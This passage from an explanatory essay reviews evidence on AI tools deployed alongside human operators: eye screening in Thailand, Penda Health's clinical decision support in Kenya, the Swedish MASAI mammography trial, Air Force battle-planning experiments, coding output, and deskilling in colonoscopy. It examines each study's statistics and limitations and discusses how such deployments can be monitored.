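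The hospital could examine a random sample of 90 of the 900 unflagged patients. On average it would find two cases, but finding two in 90 is compatible with anything from about 2 to 70 cases in the whole unflagged group. A larger sample would narrow the range but would require examining many healthy people. The hospital could instead wait until missed patients become ill, but this works only if it hears about those who go elsewhere.

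If an operator cancels an AI agent's command, nobody learns whether it would have caused damage. An independent reviewer can judge this for a sample of cancelled commands, preferably without knowing who cancelled them or why.

### Eye screening in Thailand

An early medical deployment showed how much working conditions matter. Google had developed a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, in photographs of the eye. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede and colleagues studied its use in 11 Thai clinics. Nurses took the photographs, often in rooms they couldn't darken properly, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Those patients were supposed to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the photograph looked fine. Slow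 internet connections also delayed screening.

The model had been strict about image quality because guessing from a poor image might miss disease, but this meant that some patients had to travel. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the system on more than 7,600 patients in Thai primary care and found it about as accurate as retina specialists, so the early trouble didn't prove that the technology couldn't work there.

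### An AI safety net in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), written by staff from Penda and OpenAI, describes how the clinics introduced AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to review a clinician's notes during a visit.

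In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to request advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits and often ignored good suggestions. The next version ran automatically. It showed a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell for advice the clinician could open, and a red pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge.

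Penda took several attempts to settle when the check should run. It first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. The team decided to run it whenever a clinician finished an important field in the record. The green tick was useful too, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

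From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, storing alerts that nobody saw. The main measure of use was the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last AI check in at least one category still produced a red alert.

At first the share left in red was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts made little difference. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that many responses came too late, because the system slowed down when many people used it at once. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and managers asked clinicians to write notes during the visit. From March, colleagues coached one another, and each clinician with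 the tool saw how their rate compared with others'. The share then fell to 20 per cent with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent without it.

Independent physicians who didn't know which visits involved the AI rated the records of 5,666 visits.

| Errors | Reduction in the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction from March (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
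| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The pattern suggests that the faster response and the coaching mattered, but the intervals for the two periods overlap, and Penda changed several things at once. A hospital that bought the same model and left out the coaching shouldn't expect to match Penda's March figures.

Physicians rated the visits from the written record, so a tool that prompts fuller notes can improve the score more than it improves care. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped carry it out.

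The results also show why Penda couldn't rely on the AI's colours to count errors. Physicians found a treatment error in 68.1 per cent of visits where the last treatment check was red, but also in 33.6 per cent of those where it was green. A manager who tracked only the red alerts would have missed the errors in the green visits. If managers compare how often each clinician gets a red alert, clinicians may also learn to write whatever turns the alert green.

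### The randomized trial that followed

Four days after the rollout ended, a trial began in the same network, this time with patients' health as the main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients whom 103 clinical officers treated at 16 clinics. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

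Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI support (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups drew on the clinics in different proportions, with one clinic supplying 23 per cent of the AI group and 9 per cent of the other. The result rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

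With AI, records were better and, as in the rollout, expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But there was no detectable difference in treatment failure. Many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so better decisions can make little difference to outcomes.

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered 918 mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the experts thought 716 of those decisions were unjustified. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it may show what happens without a campaign like the one in March. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the rollout, and if they had learned from it,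 the trial would understate the tool's effect.

The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish equal safety, because detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. An integration fault also emerged in real use, when a configuration error temporarily gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the AI.

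### Breast screening in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was large enough, and followed participants for long enough, to look for missed cases. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its estimated risk, and marked suspicious areas for them.

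In an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion*. This was enough to suggest that detection had not fallen. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the full trial the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, and radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

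The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening or within two years. Detecting more cancers doesn't prove that fewer were missed, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the results for 105,934 randomized women.

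| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that using AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher, so the result narrowly met the limit. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but chance could easily produce that difference.

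Sensitivity rose significantly. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, so most of the rise came from finding more cancers at screening and only a little from fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have caused symptoms, and a two-year follow-up can't distinguish the two groups.

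MASAI is still among the best evidence that an AI and its operators can work safely together, because it tested the complete reading procedure in a working screening programme and then tracked the missed cancers that appeared later. Results from routine use elsewhere agree with it. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling similar numbers of women. The radiologists chose which viewer to use for each exam, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized one.

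Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in screening. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, told Lund University that starting is fairly easy and in principle only requires connecting the software to existing IT systems. That may be enough to make the software run, but a region with different scanners or a different way of assigning readers would still need its own checks before it could rely on MASAI's results.

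### The US Air Force's battle-management experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI for planning in a series of two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). At these events, companies build software alongside the officers who try it in simulated operations.

The second event, in summer 2025, involved choosing a weapon system for each target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to review one company's solutions to a single problem.

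In the third event, seven teams built tools that propose courses of action, such as a bomber's route with its refuelling and escort. Henley (2026) reported on the event for the Air Force in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and DVIDS, the US military's media service, carries the same account. The AI tools produced plans up to 90 per cent faster than traditional methods, and 97 per cent of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options were viable.

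| Published figure | What a reader would need to interpret it |
|---|---|
| 97% of the best system's plans were viable | The number of plans, the other systems' results, and who judged viability |
| 48% of people's options were viable | The number of operators, their experience, and the spread between them |
| Up to 90% faster than traditional methods | The time an operator then needs to check a plan and choose |

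The account doesn't say whether the judges were independent of the developers or knew which plans came from a machine. It also compares the best of several systems with typical human performance. If seven systems each had a true viability rate of 85 per cent and each produced 30 plans, chance alone would lift the best system's score to about 93 per cent on average. That wouldn't explain a gap as wide as 97 against 48 per cent, but it is a reason to expect the winner to score lower when tested again.

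More seriously, the account gives no figure for the quality of the plans officers chose with the AI's help, even though officers are supposed to make the final decision. If a plan arrives in one minute and an officer takes ten minutes to check it, the decision takes 11 minutes instead of 19, a saving of 42 per cent. If the officer approves it unread, the saving is much larger and no human has checked the plan. The organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant output), but even the best system produced some plans that weren't viable, and the account doesn't report whether officers noticed them. In the second event, the Air Force did compare people alone with people using the software and collected data on workload, but the public account gives no accuracy or spread for the combined teams.

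These figures indicate only that, in a simulated exercise, at least one system quickly produced plans that judges rated viable far more often than people's plans. That justifies further testing, but it can't show that officers make better decisions with the system or that they would catch its bad plans in combat.

In May 2026, a larger event joined tools from different companies into one workflow. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes the officer in charge saying that data analysis was "ongoing". The only figure for operators comes from a captain, who said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. A week of practice may account for part of the gain. ExecutiveGov reported that researchers collected workload data again at another event in September 2026, but gave no results. The Air Force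 may hold better evidence than it has published. According to the same report, tools that perform well at these events can move to classified networks for operational use, so whoever approves that step ought to see the joint results first.

### More code without as much more software

A large gain in one task can also produce a smaller gain in the final product. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

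Part of the gap could arise because writing code is only part of the work on a release. An increase of 180 per cent means that developers produce code 2.8 times as fast. If writing code originally took 36 per cent of the time for a release, and everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, takes as long as before, each release now takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77 per cent, of the original time. That allows 30 per cent more releases. The 36 per cent is an assumption chosen to produce this result, not a finding. Developers may also have written more code for the same features, or released smaller changes.

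Whatever the cause, a company that measured only coding activity would greatly overestimate the benefit. It might also miss a new risk, since reviewers who receive nearly three times as much code may check each change less carefully. Monitoring should therefore include the work that follows the AI's task, for example by tracking the length of the review queue and the number of faults that users find.

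### Skills that change over months

Operators can also lose skill at a task when an AI does part of it, which matters when the AI fails or is unavailable. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after.

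According to the summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

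Zhou's main concern is that the two groups of patients may have differed, since the study was observational. The later group contained more men, who have adenomas more often, so detection should have risen slightly. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age and still found a decline, but they couldn't adjust for everything. They didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when most of the inspection takes place. If doctors were busier that winter and hurried, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill.

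Other critics accept the decline but dispute that it is necessarily harmful. In the letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with a reliable AI practise spotting adenomas less and attend more to other parts of the examination. They argue that this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses. They also suggested that a loss of skill, like carry-over in a crossover study, could affect the comparison groups in trials of AI and exaggerate its benefit.

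A longer study, described in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and more than 4,700 matched examinations. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the others stayed about the same. However, the team included developers of the AI system, and the study covered a single centre. The two studies together leave the risk of deskilling unsettled. Perhaps the Polish doctors would have recovered after an initial dip, or perhaps the centres differed in how much their doctors relied on AI.

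Operators can also learn from using an AI. During Penda's rollout, the share of visits in which the first AI check was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among those who did not. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. But the tenth of clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse towards the end, so the average can improve even when some people have stopped paying attention. To find out whether the rest had learned, Penda would have to turn the alerts off for a while and see whether the improvement lasted.

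Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend regular practice without AI in colonoscopy, and separate records of performance with and without it. A hospital has to start measuring before it introduces the AI, and it needs many cases. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, it would need about 820 examinations without AI in each period. The Polish doctors averaged only about 34 later examinations each, so the margin of error on one doctor's detection rate would be about 15 percentage points, too wide to show who had lost skill.

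If the AI does help, practising without it is also worse for patients. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations, where a missed adenoma harms nobody, but this wouldn't test how thoroughly they move the camera.
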